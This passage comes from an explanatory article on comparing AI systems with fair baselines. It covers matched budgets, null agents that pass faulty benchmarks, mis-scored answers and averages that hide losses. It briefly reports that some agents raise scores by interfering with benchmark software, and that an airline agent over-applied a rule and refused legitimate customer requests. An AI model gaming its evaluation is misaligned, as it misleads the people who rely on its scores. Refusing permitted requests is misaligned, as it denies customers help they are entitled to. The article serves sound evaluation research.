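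Information split among agents is another promising case, though in the experiment with four candidates, debate beat voting but still did worse than chance. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of those debates. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests two further conditions: an outside checker that rejects bad changes, and models that make different mistakes. His small trials of these were inconclusive. Mixing two models made their errors less alike but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points.

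All of these experiments used small models or models from 2025 and earlier, so they are better evidence for how to run a fair comparison than for what teams of the strongest 2026 models can do.

### Other advantages that shrank

Kapoor and colleagues raised doubts about unmatched budgets in 2024, when they tested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, explored alternatives or reflected on their mistakes. One simple baseline, called warming, asked the model again if its program failed the example tests, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared an agent with such a baseline on HumanEval.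 They left open whether elaborate designs would help on harder programming tasks.

Memory systems for agents have a similar problem. They turn past conversations into summaries, lists of facts or graphs, and search those when a question comes in. Plain retrieval, a simpler method, cuts the raw conversations into chunks and fetches the ones most similar to the question. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven memory systems with plain retrieval on three benchmarks and with three models, for a total of 99 comparisons. By a count from the published scores, the memory systems won 22 of the 99 when the baseline searched once and nine when it searched twice. The count of 22 is fairer, because He and colleagues set each memory system to read roughly as large a share of its store as the single-search baseline, or a larger one.

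Memory did help with some questions. On one benchmark, a system called SimpleMem scored 73.6%, while plain retrieval, a single search of the raw record, scored 77.6%. SimpleMem missed questions worth 12 points that plain retrieval got right, which implies that it also gained about eight points on questions that plain retrieval missed. When He and colleagues let SimpleMem search the raw conversations as well, its score rose to 82.8%. Without the baseline, SimpleMem's developers would have had little reason to suspect that its summaries were losing information.

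The benchmarks also leave memory systems little room to improve on the baseline. On some, keyword search alone answers more than half of the questions. In a separate test on web tasks, where agents stored lessons from earlier attempts, memory systems could beat plain retrieval of those attempts.

Very simple rules do well at finding which part of a large application has failed. Such applications consist of many small programs, called microservices. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran ten published methods and six simple ones on eleven test systems. One of the simple rules flags any measurement that jumps past a threshold after the failure, then ranks components by the size of the jump. It beat every published method on one of the three applications in a widely used benchmark. In each of the four scenarios in another benchmark, the most accurate method was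 one of the simple baselines that came with the benchmark.

In AI safety research, simple baselines have changed opinions of sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few active at once, in the hope that each stands for a recognisable concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested whether they help to detect concepts inside a model and steer its output. Prompting was the best way to steer. For detection, the best method was to take the average activity on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

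In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave sparse autoencoders a more favourable test. They trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on more than 100 datasets, and included conditions in which sparse autoencoders might be expected to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. They then tested whether a researcher who already had the standard probes would do better by adding ones based on sparse autoencoders. The added probes won on some datasets but did not consistently improve the researcher's results.

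Later work disputes part of this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports that filtering out features with little effect on the output makes steering two to three times better, enough to compete with methods trained on labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept that sparse autoencoders may be a poor choice for concepts researchers can already name, but argue they are valuable for discovering unknown ones. Neither *AxBench* nor the probing study tests that claim, because both start from a list of known concepts.

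### A person working without the system

For a system meant to assist people, the natural baseline is the same people working without it, and the resource to measure is often their time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, which the research organisation METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI tools for each task, to keep easy tasks from collecting in one group.

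Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A survey would therefore have shown a clear time saving. The finding applies to experienced developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising it to other developers.

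METR began a second experiment later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither group's interval rules out zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable because the baseline had become hard to measure. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the estimates understate its benefit. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are only weak evidence of how much more.

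## How can faulty tasks or scoring settle the result in advance?

Even when a system is compared with the right baseline on an equal budget, faulty tasks or scoring can produce a result that has little to do with its ability. Some benchmark tasks pass an agent that has done nothing, and others fail every agent, including one that does the task correctly. A false win or false loss is a reported win or loss caused by such faults. Designers can catch many of them with two quick test runs per task.

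### Two error rates

An oracle can make two mistakes. Write $\alpha$ for the probability that it passes a run that didn't do the task, and $\beta$ for the probability that it fails a run that did. If a system really does a share $p$ of the tasks, its expected score is

$$\hat{p} = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

If the baseline really does a share $q$, and the oracle treats both alike, the expected lead is

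$$\hat{p}-\hat{q} = (1-\alpha-\beta)(p-q)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a real lead of 10 points shrinks to 7. Scoring errors that occur at the same rates for the system and the baseline shrink the measured gap between them, but reverse it only if $\alpha + \beta$ is greater than 1.

Unequal errors can reverse a result much more easily. Suppose an oracle never passes a wrong answer but rejects 30% of the system's correct answers because they include cents, while it accepts all of the baseline's correct answers, which are rounded to whole dollars. A system that is right on 80% of tasks then scores 56% and loses to a baseline that is right on 70%.

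The formula also shows how to measure the two rates. A null agent does none of the tasks, so $p$ is 0 and its score is $\alpha$. A reference solution, which is known to be correct, has a $p$ of 1 and scores $1-\beta$.

### Passing by doing nothing

In τ-bench, a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer, must follow a company's written rules and can change a database of bookings or orders. The agent passes a task if the final database matches the correct one and, for some tasks, its replies contain required text. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that did nothing. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, on which an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

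The null agent passed because τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing, so an oracle that checks only the final state passes both. On a scale where the null agent's 38% is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the GPT-4o agent's 35% becomes (35 − 38)/(100 − 38) = −0.05.

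Repeating the tasks makes the comparison worse. To reward reliability, some benchmarks count a task as passed only if the agent succeeds several times in a row. The null agent still scores 38% no matter how many repetitions are required, while any agent that makes occasional mistakes scores lower.

A high null score can also make a benchmark report a decline as a gain. Suppose 38% of tasks call for a refusal. A baseline completes half of the legitimate requests and leaves the database unchanged in 40% of the others, for a total score of 46%. A new version, which gives up more easily, completes only 35% of the legitimate requests but leaves the database unchanged in 90% of the others, for a total of 56%. The score rises by ten points, although customers with legitimate requests now get less help.

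One remedy is to pair each request the agent should refuse with a nearly identical one it should grant, and give credit only for getting both right. An agent that does nothing then fails every pair, and so does an agent that grants everything.

Some null strategies score higher than doing nothing. Some τ-bench tasks require only a short string in the reply, such as "4". An agent that printed the whole database passed those tasks as well, which raised its scores to 40% and 9.6%. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses a language model to judge some answers, and Zhu and colleagues found that the model accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips, includes a task that averages a list of numbers after rescaling them to add up to 1. That average depends only on the length of the list, so a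 program can ignore the numbers and still return the correct result.

### Always answering "unsafe"

A null agent can do well even when every item has a clear right answer. R-Judge shows a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each was safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

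$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Take an agent that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so $R = 1$. Its verdicts are right as often as unsafe records occur, so $P = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of unsafe records. Therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, compared this score with those of 21 models from 2024 and 2025. Five models scored below the constant answer, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

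F1 also hides large differences among the models above that line. The F1 for Llama-3.1-8B in this table is calculated from its other two scores.

| | Safe records recognised | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0% | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 97% | 0.76 | 0.702 |

Llama-3.1-8B called almost every record unsafe. o3-mini rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly half of the unsafe records. Their F1 scores are still nearly equal. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records, clearly separates them. A system that gives the same answer for every record scores 0.5 on this measure.

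The score for always giving the same answer depends on choices unrelated to ability. If 90% of the records were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.95. If R-Judge treated "safe" as the label to detect, always answering "unsafe" would score 0 and always answering "safe" would score 0.64.

Designers who test only one null agent may also set the floor too low. An agent that ignores the record and answers "unsafe" with probability $g$ has a recall of $g$ and a precision of $\pi$, so its F1 is roughly $2\pi g/(\pi+g)$, which grows with $g$. On R-Judge, a coin-flipping agent would get about 0.51, which is 0.18 lower than one that always answers "unsafe". It makes sense to try several null agents and report the best score.

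### When a random agent beats the models

A null score above zero need not be a fault if the designers publish it. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. The score, out of 100, combines finishing the experiment (15%), accuracy (35%) and showing the patterns that people typically show (50%). An agent that pressed random valid keys scored 31.3 on average. It finished every session, which none of the four tested models did, and finishing alone earned it 15 points on most tasks.

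Alibaba's Qwen3 model scored 26.4, five points below the random agent. Without that floor, a reader might take the score as a sign of modest ability. Qwen3 scored so low mainly because it often stopped early. In the 41 of its 100 sessions with enough data to measure, it averaged 48.3.

In one experiment, the participant collects rewards from a patch that slowly runs out and has to decide when to move to a fresh one. All four models scored below the random agent, which pressed keys at random. The models chose to stay 96% of the time, and the random agent earned more because it left closer to the best moment.

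| | Foraging score |
|---|---|
| Random agent | 32.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.9 |

Kimi's shortfall is small enough to be noise, given how much its sessions varied. The result also concerns inexpensive models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, scored 77.7 in a single session.

Fernandez and colleagues also used the random agent to repair the benchmark. After an early run, they found that random responses passed four of their statistical tests too easily, so they tightened two, dropped one and replaced the other. In the released version, the random agent passes each test in fewer than half of its sessions.

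### Scoring that ignores the work

Scoring errors can give a null agent full marks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that WildClawBench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, gave an empty submission full credit. The score fell from 1 to 0 once they added a check that the submitted file was valid. The agent got the original credit without using any trick, but some agents raise their scores by interfering with a benchmark's software. Designers can make such interference harder by keeping tests and answers out of agents' reach.

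ComtradeBench's own developers found that it had two faults that concealed each other. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes its task, in which an agent must download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. The scorer checked the format, the activity log and the number of rows the agent claimed to have submitted, but never compared the records with the true ones.

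| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 |
| Invented records with a consistent report | 0.987 |
| An empty file with a tidy log | 0.648 |

Attaching a contradictory report to the correct records cost 0.398, so the scorer was grading the report.

The other fault was in the program that connected each model to the data service. That program retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model had almost nothing to decide. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no model scored 96.8.

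Repairing one fault wasn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues scored the records against the truth but left the program in charge, all seven models still tied. When they gave the models control but kept the old scorer, it misgraded the differences. With both repairs, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 to 0. Some of the zeros may be false losses introduced by the repair, because a model now has to write out the entire cleaned set itself and can fail at that copying after making every earlier decision well.

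### Right answers marked wrong

False losses are harder to notice, because a low score on a difficult benchmark looks plausible. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined nine benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to a case, such as a tax return. They kept the models' answers fixed, corrected one benchmark error at a time, and rescored the answers.

In RuleArena Tax, a line of the form tells the taxpayer to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers did the subtraction but didn't change negative results to zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 instead of 0 and concluded that the taxpayer was due a refund of $387. The taxpayer actually owed $703, but the benchmark marked that answer wrong. Adding the missing step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

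An error in the LegalBench tax task had a much larger effect. Its scorer deleted the decimal point before reading a number, so an answer of $259,487.13 became $25,948,713 and failed against a reference of $259,487. A second error made every answer fail when the reference was zero. The scorer divided the answer by the reference plus 0.1 and required a result within 0.1 of 1, so the correct answer of 0 gave 0 and failed.

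| | RuleArena Tax, of 300 | Corrected | LegalBench tax task, of 96 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 9 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 8 | 88 |

On LegalBench, the original scorer rejected about nine in ten acceptable answers, and the models scored almost the same. Correcting the scorer moved Luna from first place to last. Because each model gave only one answer per case and the gaps were so small, both rankings are weak evidence of how the models compare. On RuleArena, the ranking stayed the same after correction, but Haiku's lead over Gemma fell from 14 cases to four.

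The audit also found errors that inflated a model's score. ConditionalQA, which asks questions about official documents, averaged scores only over questions with a usable prediction. Gemma had no usable prediction for 53 of the 285 questions but scored 58.0%, close to the 58.6% for Haiku, which answered all of them. Counting the missing predictions as zero lowered Gemma's score to 47.2%. Some predictions may be missing because the output was badly formatted, but a user would still have no answer.

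Sometimes a task itself contains wrong information. In OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, later tasks give the system intermediate amounts as steps already solved. Xiao and Cai found that some of these amounts were too low. They built an amended version of the task, with 69 cases, to test how the amounts affected the final answers. Haiku got 50 cases right with the original amounts, 68 with corrected ones and 69 with none. The other two models also got all 69 right without the amounts, but lost only three or four cases when given the faulty ones. The same faulty amounts can therefore create a gap between systems that do equally well without them.

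Some tasks have no answer that always passes. The strict test set of PolicyGuardBench has 11,545 records, including 60 groups of identical items with conflicting labels. A system that gives identical items the same answer must disagree with at least 61 labels, a small loss that no improvement to the system can remove.

Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect, and relied on models, without legal or tax experts, for part of the reading. Their preprint shows what can go wrong and how much it can matter, but it doesn't give an error rate for benchmarks in general.

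### Tasks that no agent solves

A task with a pass rate of zero may be very hard, or it may be broken. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, used the development records of Terminal-Bench 3, in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. Of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no honest pass. The preprint sorts them by what other test runs and reviews revealed:

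| Evidence | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| The task could be passed only by getting round the oracle | 4 |
| The records didn't establish that the task could be solved | 21 |
| Reference solution passed and no other fault appeared | 78 |

Two tasks scored 0% for very different reasons. On iron-codex, the reference solution worked, but the agent failed in 33 attempts, writing a median of about 275,000 tokens in each. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any real work.

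The 47 doubtful tasks have little effect on comparisons between agents. Every agent fails them, so they can shrink a lead but not reverse it. They make up 7% of the benchmark, and removing them would raise a 10-point lead to 10.8 points. They matter more for claims about what current agents cannot do, because 47 of the 125 tasks that support such claims are unreliable evidence.

The 78 remaining tasks vary in how well supported they are. For 53 of them, the developers had run the reference solution only once. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues don't claim that these tasks are intrinsically hard, or that agents failed at the part the author meant to be difficult. An agent may have used up its attempts installing software.

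### Checking every task from both sides

The basic safeguard is to require that every task fail a null agent and pass a reference solution. Each pair of results points to a different repair:

| | Reference solution passes | Reference solution fails |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent fails | Keep the task, subject to further checks | Repair the task, the reference or the oracle |
| Null agent passes | Make success depend on doing the work | Repair the oracle before anything else |

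For tasks with partial credit, the gap between the two scores is the benchmark's headroom, or how much room it leaves for systems to differ. The τ-bench airline tasks have at most 62 points of headroom between the null agent's score and a perfect score.

These checks need not add much work. Reference solutions and empty submissions together made up about a tenth of the 28,801 runs in the Terminal-Bench records. Designers have to send both through the same software, time limits and oracle as the systems under test, though, because some faults appear only there. In one CogArena experiment, for example, participants judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, but the agents received one screenshot per step, and a single screenshot contains no motion. A person watching the screen could do the task without revealing the problem. CogArena reports this limitation, and also reports that no people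 have yet completed its versions of the ten experiments. The benchmark therefore has a measured floor, but no comparable check that high scores are achievable.

Tasks can also break after they have been checked. Human experts had confirmed that the tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, could be solved. But some tasks used live websites, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. They estimated that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points, the most that 13 of 46 tasks could account for. OSWorld had no automatic reference solution, which its developers could have run regularly to find tasks that had stopped working.

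The screening should cover the tasks a system passed as well as those it failed. Developers naturally look into their own system's failures first. If they remove only the faulty tasks they find there, they eliminate false losses but keep false wins, so the system's score rises even if every removal was justified. Running both checks on all tasks before testing any system avoids this.

### What the two checks miss

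A reference solution can pass because it contains the same error as the oracle. When Xiao and Cai reran the OpenExempt program that calculates the intermediate amounts, it reproduced the published values, including those that conflicted with the benchmark's final answers. In RuleArena Tax, a reference solution taken from the faulty program would likewise pass on all 27 affected cases.

Two errors in a reference can also cancel out. In a case from DeonticBench, another benchmark on legal rules, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law grants $2,000 for each of them. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, and so reaches the correct total of $4,000. The mistake would show if Alice supported nobody, because the program would then grant her nothing instead of $2,000.

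The most direct protection against shared errors is a second reference solution, written from the rules independently of the first. RuleArena Tax already contained something close to one, a separate program that checked the use of individual rules. That program applied the instruction to enter zero, so comparing it with the reference solution would have revealed the conflict.

The null agent misses a different problem. It measures how often the oracle passes empty or random work, but real systems usually fail with answers that are nearly right. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair reported faults in real software, and tests check the result. In one task, a function that fits a curve to pairs of numbers must handle missing values. The test covers only pairs with both numbers missing, so it accepted a repair that stops with an error when just one is missing. An agent that changed nothing would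 fail this test and the official repair would pass, so neither would reveal the flaw. According to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass about 5% of the tasks without a correct repair, and about a quarter of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

Designers can look for such gaps by scoring deliberately wrong answers. Xiao and Cai did this for a task in TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, in which the agent must tell managers the total cost of some equipment and whether their budget covers it. They left the totals unchanged and reversed every statement about the budget. The scorer still gave full credit, because it checked only the totals.

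The reference solution is a similarly limited check, since it shows only that the oracle accepts one right answer. One question in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, asks for the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a valid query may return both or just one, but the oracle accepts only the output that matches its reference. The LegalBench scorer would also have passed most reference answers, because they were in whole dollars and had no decimal point to delete. Finding the main fault would have required testing a correct answer in another format, such as one with cents.

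Errors will still surface after publication, so designers can save every system's answers in preparation. If the mistake is in a reference or an oracle, they can correct it and rescore the saved answers of both the system and the baseline, as Xiao and Cai did. Correcting the question itself, for example by restoring a rule missing from the prompt, gives the systems new information, so both have to run the task again.

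## How does an average score hide the places where the system loses?

As the invented example with three tasks showed, a higher average score can hide a loss, even if every task is sound and the oracle never errs. The size of the loss an average can hide is mostly a matter of arithmetic, and designers can work out much of it before they test the system.

### The overall lead as a weighted sum

Split the test cases into cells, groups of cases that share a feature such as one tool, one rule or one kind of situation. If cell $c$ contains $n_c$ of the suite's $N$ cases, and the system leads the baseline by $d_c$ points there, its overall lead is

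$$D=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,d_c$$

Suppose the system scores 5 points higher than the baseline on 90 of 100 cases and 30 points lower on the other 10. Its average lead is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 points.

Small gains are enough to cover a large loss. If a cell makes up a share $w$ of the suite and the system is $L$ points behind there, the rest of the suite has to gain only $wL/(1-w)$ points to bring the total back to zero:

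| Cell's share of the suite | Loss in the cell, in points | Effect on the total | Gain elsewhere that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 50 | −2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 30 | −3.0 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 30 | −7.5 | 10.0 |

If a cell holds 2% of the suite's cases and the system fails all of them, those failures lower its average score by only two percentage points, even if the baseline passed every one. The average weights each cell by the number of cases the designers wrote for it, which may have little to do with how often that situation arises or how serious a failure would be.

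The formula assumes that the system and the baseline run the same cases. If they don't, the system can score higher than the baseline overall while scoring lower in every cell, an effect called Simpson's paradox. For example, suppose the baseline passes 90% of 50 easy cases and 30% of 50 hard ones. The system passes 80% of the same easy cases. On the hard ones, 40 of its 50 runs crash and aren't counted, and it passes 20% of the other ten. The baseline's total is 60 of 100 cases, or 60%, and the system's is 42 of 60, or 70%, although the system is ten points worse in both cells.

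### A ceiling on the fall

Developers often use a test suite to check whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one, which then serves as the baseline. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, a single-author preprint, derives a limit on how much of a defect's damage can appear in the total. Suppose a defect affects certain cases, and $b$ of them passed before. At worst, all $b$ now fail. Each failure lowers the pass rate by $1/N$, so the defect can lower the total by at most

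$$\frac{b}{N}$$

This is the same weighted sum, with one cell dropping as far as it can. Developers can calculate the largest possible drop in the average, $b/N$, before anyone introduces the defect, because they need only the old version's results and a list of the cases that use the affected part. If $b/N$ is 0.06 and they investigate only drops of more than ten points, the defect can make the system fail every one of those cases without prompting an investigation.

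A longer suite does not raise the ceiling by itself. Doubling the number of cases of every kind doubles both $b$ and $N$, which reduces noise but leaves the ceiling unchanged. Adding only cases that don't use the affected part lowers the ceiling.

### Seven deliberate defects

Yadav tested how much this matters by deliberately damaging a customer service agent that handled airline bookings on τ²-bench, a benchmark from the same family as τ-bench. One test suite had 50 tasks written by people. A language model generated the other, which had 90 scenarios, from the airline's written rules and the agent's tools. It extracted 30 requirements and wrote three scenarios for each: a routine request, an edge case and a harmless request with an adversarial flavour.

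A defect counted as detected if the pass rate dropped by more than ten percentage points and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. Yadav fixed this threshold in advance and describes it as a convention. The undamaged agent passed 50% of the hand-written tasks and 88% of the generated scenarios. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the damaged agent did worse.

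| Defect | Ceiling, hand-written | Change | Ceiling, generated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on 24-hour cancellations deleted | 4 | +6 | 0 | −4 |
| One rule reversed | 8 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| Cancellation tool removed | 6 | +4 | 9 | −8 |
| Agent always transfers to a human | 10 | +2 | 10 | −14 |
| Written rules cut to the first 40% | – | −14 | 49 | −2 |
| Tool parameter renamed | – | −12 | – | −10 |
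| Conversation cut to the last four turns | – | +8 | – | +4 |

Yadav could trace the affected cases for five of the seven defects. For four of those five, the ceiling was at or below the threshold in both suites. Only the forced-transfer defect met the criteria for detection, and only in the generated suite. The hand-written suite had two drops of more than ten points, but their intervals reached zero.

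The removed tool is the clearest case. Seven of the hand-written tasks required cancelling a reservation, and the undamaged agent had passed three of them. Without the tool the agent failed all three, which is exactly the ceiling of 3/50. Its total nevertheless rose from 25 tasks to 27, because on the other 43 tasks it passed five more than before:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{7}{50}\times(-43)}_{-6}+\underbrace{\tfrac{43}{50}\times(+11.6)}_{+10}=+4$$

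The same thing happened in a retail version, where Yadav removed the tool for exchanging delivered items. All six affected tasks that had passed now failed, but the total number of passes rose from 20 to 21 of 48. Someone comparing only the totals would have concluded that the agent had improved slightly, even though it could no longer cancel bookings or exchange goods.

Those gains were probably luck, because each task ran once per version and a language model can behave differently from run to run. Luck also inflated the measured loss. When Yadav ran the seven cancellation tasks three more times, the damaged agent failed all 21 attempts, but the undamaged agent passed only three of its 21, all on the same task. The drop within the cell shrank from 43 points to 14. At that rate, the undamaged agent passes about one of the seven tasks per run, so although the tool was certainly broken, removing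 it would lower the expected total by only about two points.

Scoring the cells separately also revealed a gain that the average hid. Deleting the rule on 24-hour cancellations affected 13 hand-written tasks, and the agent's pass rate on them rose by 31 points, with an interval from 8 to 54. With the rule in place, the agent had been applying it too widely and refusing legitimate requests. The generated suite had no scenario for this rule, so it could not have shown the gain.

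The ceiling applies only to cases that the tester knows are affected. Forcing the agent to transfer customers changed its behaviour almost everywhere, raising the share of hand-written airline conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84%. Yadav had traced only the cases that mention transfers, so the generated suite could drop by 14 points against a ceiling of 10. None of the hand-written retail tasks mentioned transfers, so their ceiling was zero, but their pass rate fell by 17 points. For a defect this widespread, the total was the better measure, and looking only at the traced cells did not help. Even so, a cut-off of 15 points would have missed the airline result.

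A change that could greatly lower the average score can also go undetected. Cutting the written rules to their first 40% affected 51 of the 90 generated scenarios and could have lowered the pass rate by as much as 49 points, but it fell by only two.

Yadav tried only one example of each kind of defect, with one model that also played the customer and judged some of the results. The hand-written suite's intervals extend about 15 points either way, so a ten-point drop would have been hard to establish regardless of the ceiling. Yadav decided to score the cells separately only after seeing the totals. The preprint's percentages may therefore not hold for other agents, but $b/N$ is arithmetic and does not depend on them.

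### Breaking one part at a time

An experiment without run-to-run noise shows the dilution more clearly. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, a preprint from the company Lumivate, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested an agent that takes food and drink orders. Much of such an agent is ordinary software around the language model, such as a filter for off-topic requests or a program that matches a customer's words to the product catalogue. The researchers wrote a cell of tests for each part, 238 cases in all, and the undamaged agent passed every case. They then disabled seven parts, one at a time.

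| Part disabled | Cases in its cell | Change in the cell, in points | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for off-topic requests | 11 | −36 | −1.7 |
| Detection of the customer's intent | 20 | −25 | −4.2 |
| Decision to escalate | 16 | −50 | −4.6 |
| Security scan | 19 | −63 | −5.0 |
| Rewriting of requests | 15 | −80 | −5.9 |
| Splitting of requests into steps | 11 | −91 | −5.9 |
| Matching to the catalogue | 21 | −95 | −26.5 |

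The off-topic filter is the simplest example. Disabling it made four of its 11 cases fail and changed nothing else, and 4/238 is 1.7%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a cell's score was almost bound to fall when they disabled the part it tests. They present the small changes in the total as their main discovery, but those follow largely from the sizes of the cells, since none of the first six in the table holds more than 9% of the suite. When they repeated the experiment for a second client with only 16 cases, the same faults lowered the total by 6 to 38 points. The damage mostly stayed local, which arithmetic did not guarantee. Each of the first six faults changed between one and three cells. The fault in catalogue matching changed nine, because many other parts use its output. The pattern of changed cells therefore helped to show what had broken, which the total could not have done.

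These tests never call the language model, so they give the same result every time. A drop of 1.7 points from a perfect score therefore means four real failures, and a developer who investigates every failure would find them. Diluting failures in an average does the most harm when the total score also varies by chance, as it did for the airline agent.

A table of cells can only show failures that its test cases cover. When Zhang and colleagues reintroduced two of the ordering agent's past bugs, no cell's score changed, because no test covered the behaviour. A worse bug had once reached customers, and for a time about half of explicit order confirmations produced no order. The cell for that part of the agent contained no cases. Zhang and colleagues mark such a cell as uncovered, so that nobody mistakes a lack of tests for a perfect score. Many reports would leave it out or show it as free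 of failures.

### Leads that do not hold everywhere

The defects in both experiments were deliberate. In ordinary comparisons, too, systems with better averages often lose somewhere.

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 48 tasks from published computer science papers. They deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and asked agents to write something better, with the deleted code as the baseline. An agent gets a combined score, but passes only if it meets a threshold on every measure and every held-out workload. Most of the runs that beat the baseline on the combined score missed at least one threshold.

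One task concerns a method for generating video faster. To pass, an agent's version has to take at most 96% of the baseline's time on every clip and stay within narrow limits on three measures of image quality. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip, and on average its pictures were closer to those of the slow, exact method, but it failed because the image quality of two clips was too low. No agent passed this task. Because each task has its own formula for combining the measures, some runs also met every threshold with a combined score no higher than the baseline's.

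Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained two robot-control models to complete tasks without bumping into nearby objects. Average success rose by 8.5 points for one model and 6.9 for the other, and the average penalty for unwanted contact fell by 36% and 24%. But success and contact both improved in only eight of the 20 combinations of task and model. The other 12 may not all be losses, because a tie on either measure would also keep a combination out of the eight.

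For methods that find the failed part of a large application, Hu and colleagues checked whether an overall lead held on each of the systems in a benchmark. One of their examples compares two published methods, RCD and BARO, on four traffic scenarios:

| Scenario | Cases | RCD | BARO | RCD's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High traffic | 26 | 0.0% | 15.4% | −15.4 |
| Low traffic | 26 | 34.6% | 15.4% | +19.2 |
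| Temporal 1 | 8 | 62.5% | 25.0% | +37.5 |
| Temporal 2 | 8 | 37.5% | 25.0% | +12.5 |

RCD leads by 13.5 points if each scenario counts equally, but by 7.4 if each case does, because the two scenarios with eight cases then lose most of their weight. On this evidence, BARO is the better choice for an operator with heavy traffic, whichever average the leaderboard uses.

Hu and colleagues compared 23 pairs of published methods in this way and found that seven of the overall leads reversed on at least one system. They recommend comparing the lead with its spread, the standard deviation of the differences across systems. Only one of the 15 leads larger than their spread reversed on any system, compared with six of the eight leads smaller than their spread. In the RCD example, the spread is about 22 points, well above the lead.

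Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Among four numbers, none can lie more than 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, so an average lead of more than 1.5 times its spread cannot reverse on any of the four systems. Comparing the lead with the spread describes the systems already tested but does not reliably predict results on new ones. When Hu and colleagues held one system out and calculated the lead and spread from the others, the method with the higher average lost on the held-out system in 4 of 19 decisions where the lead exceeded the spread and 4 of 17 where it didn't.

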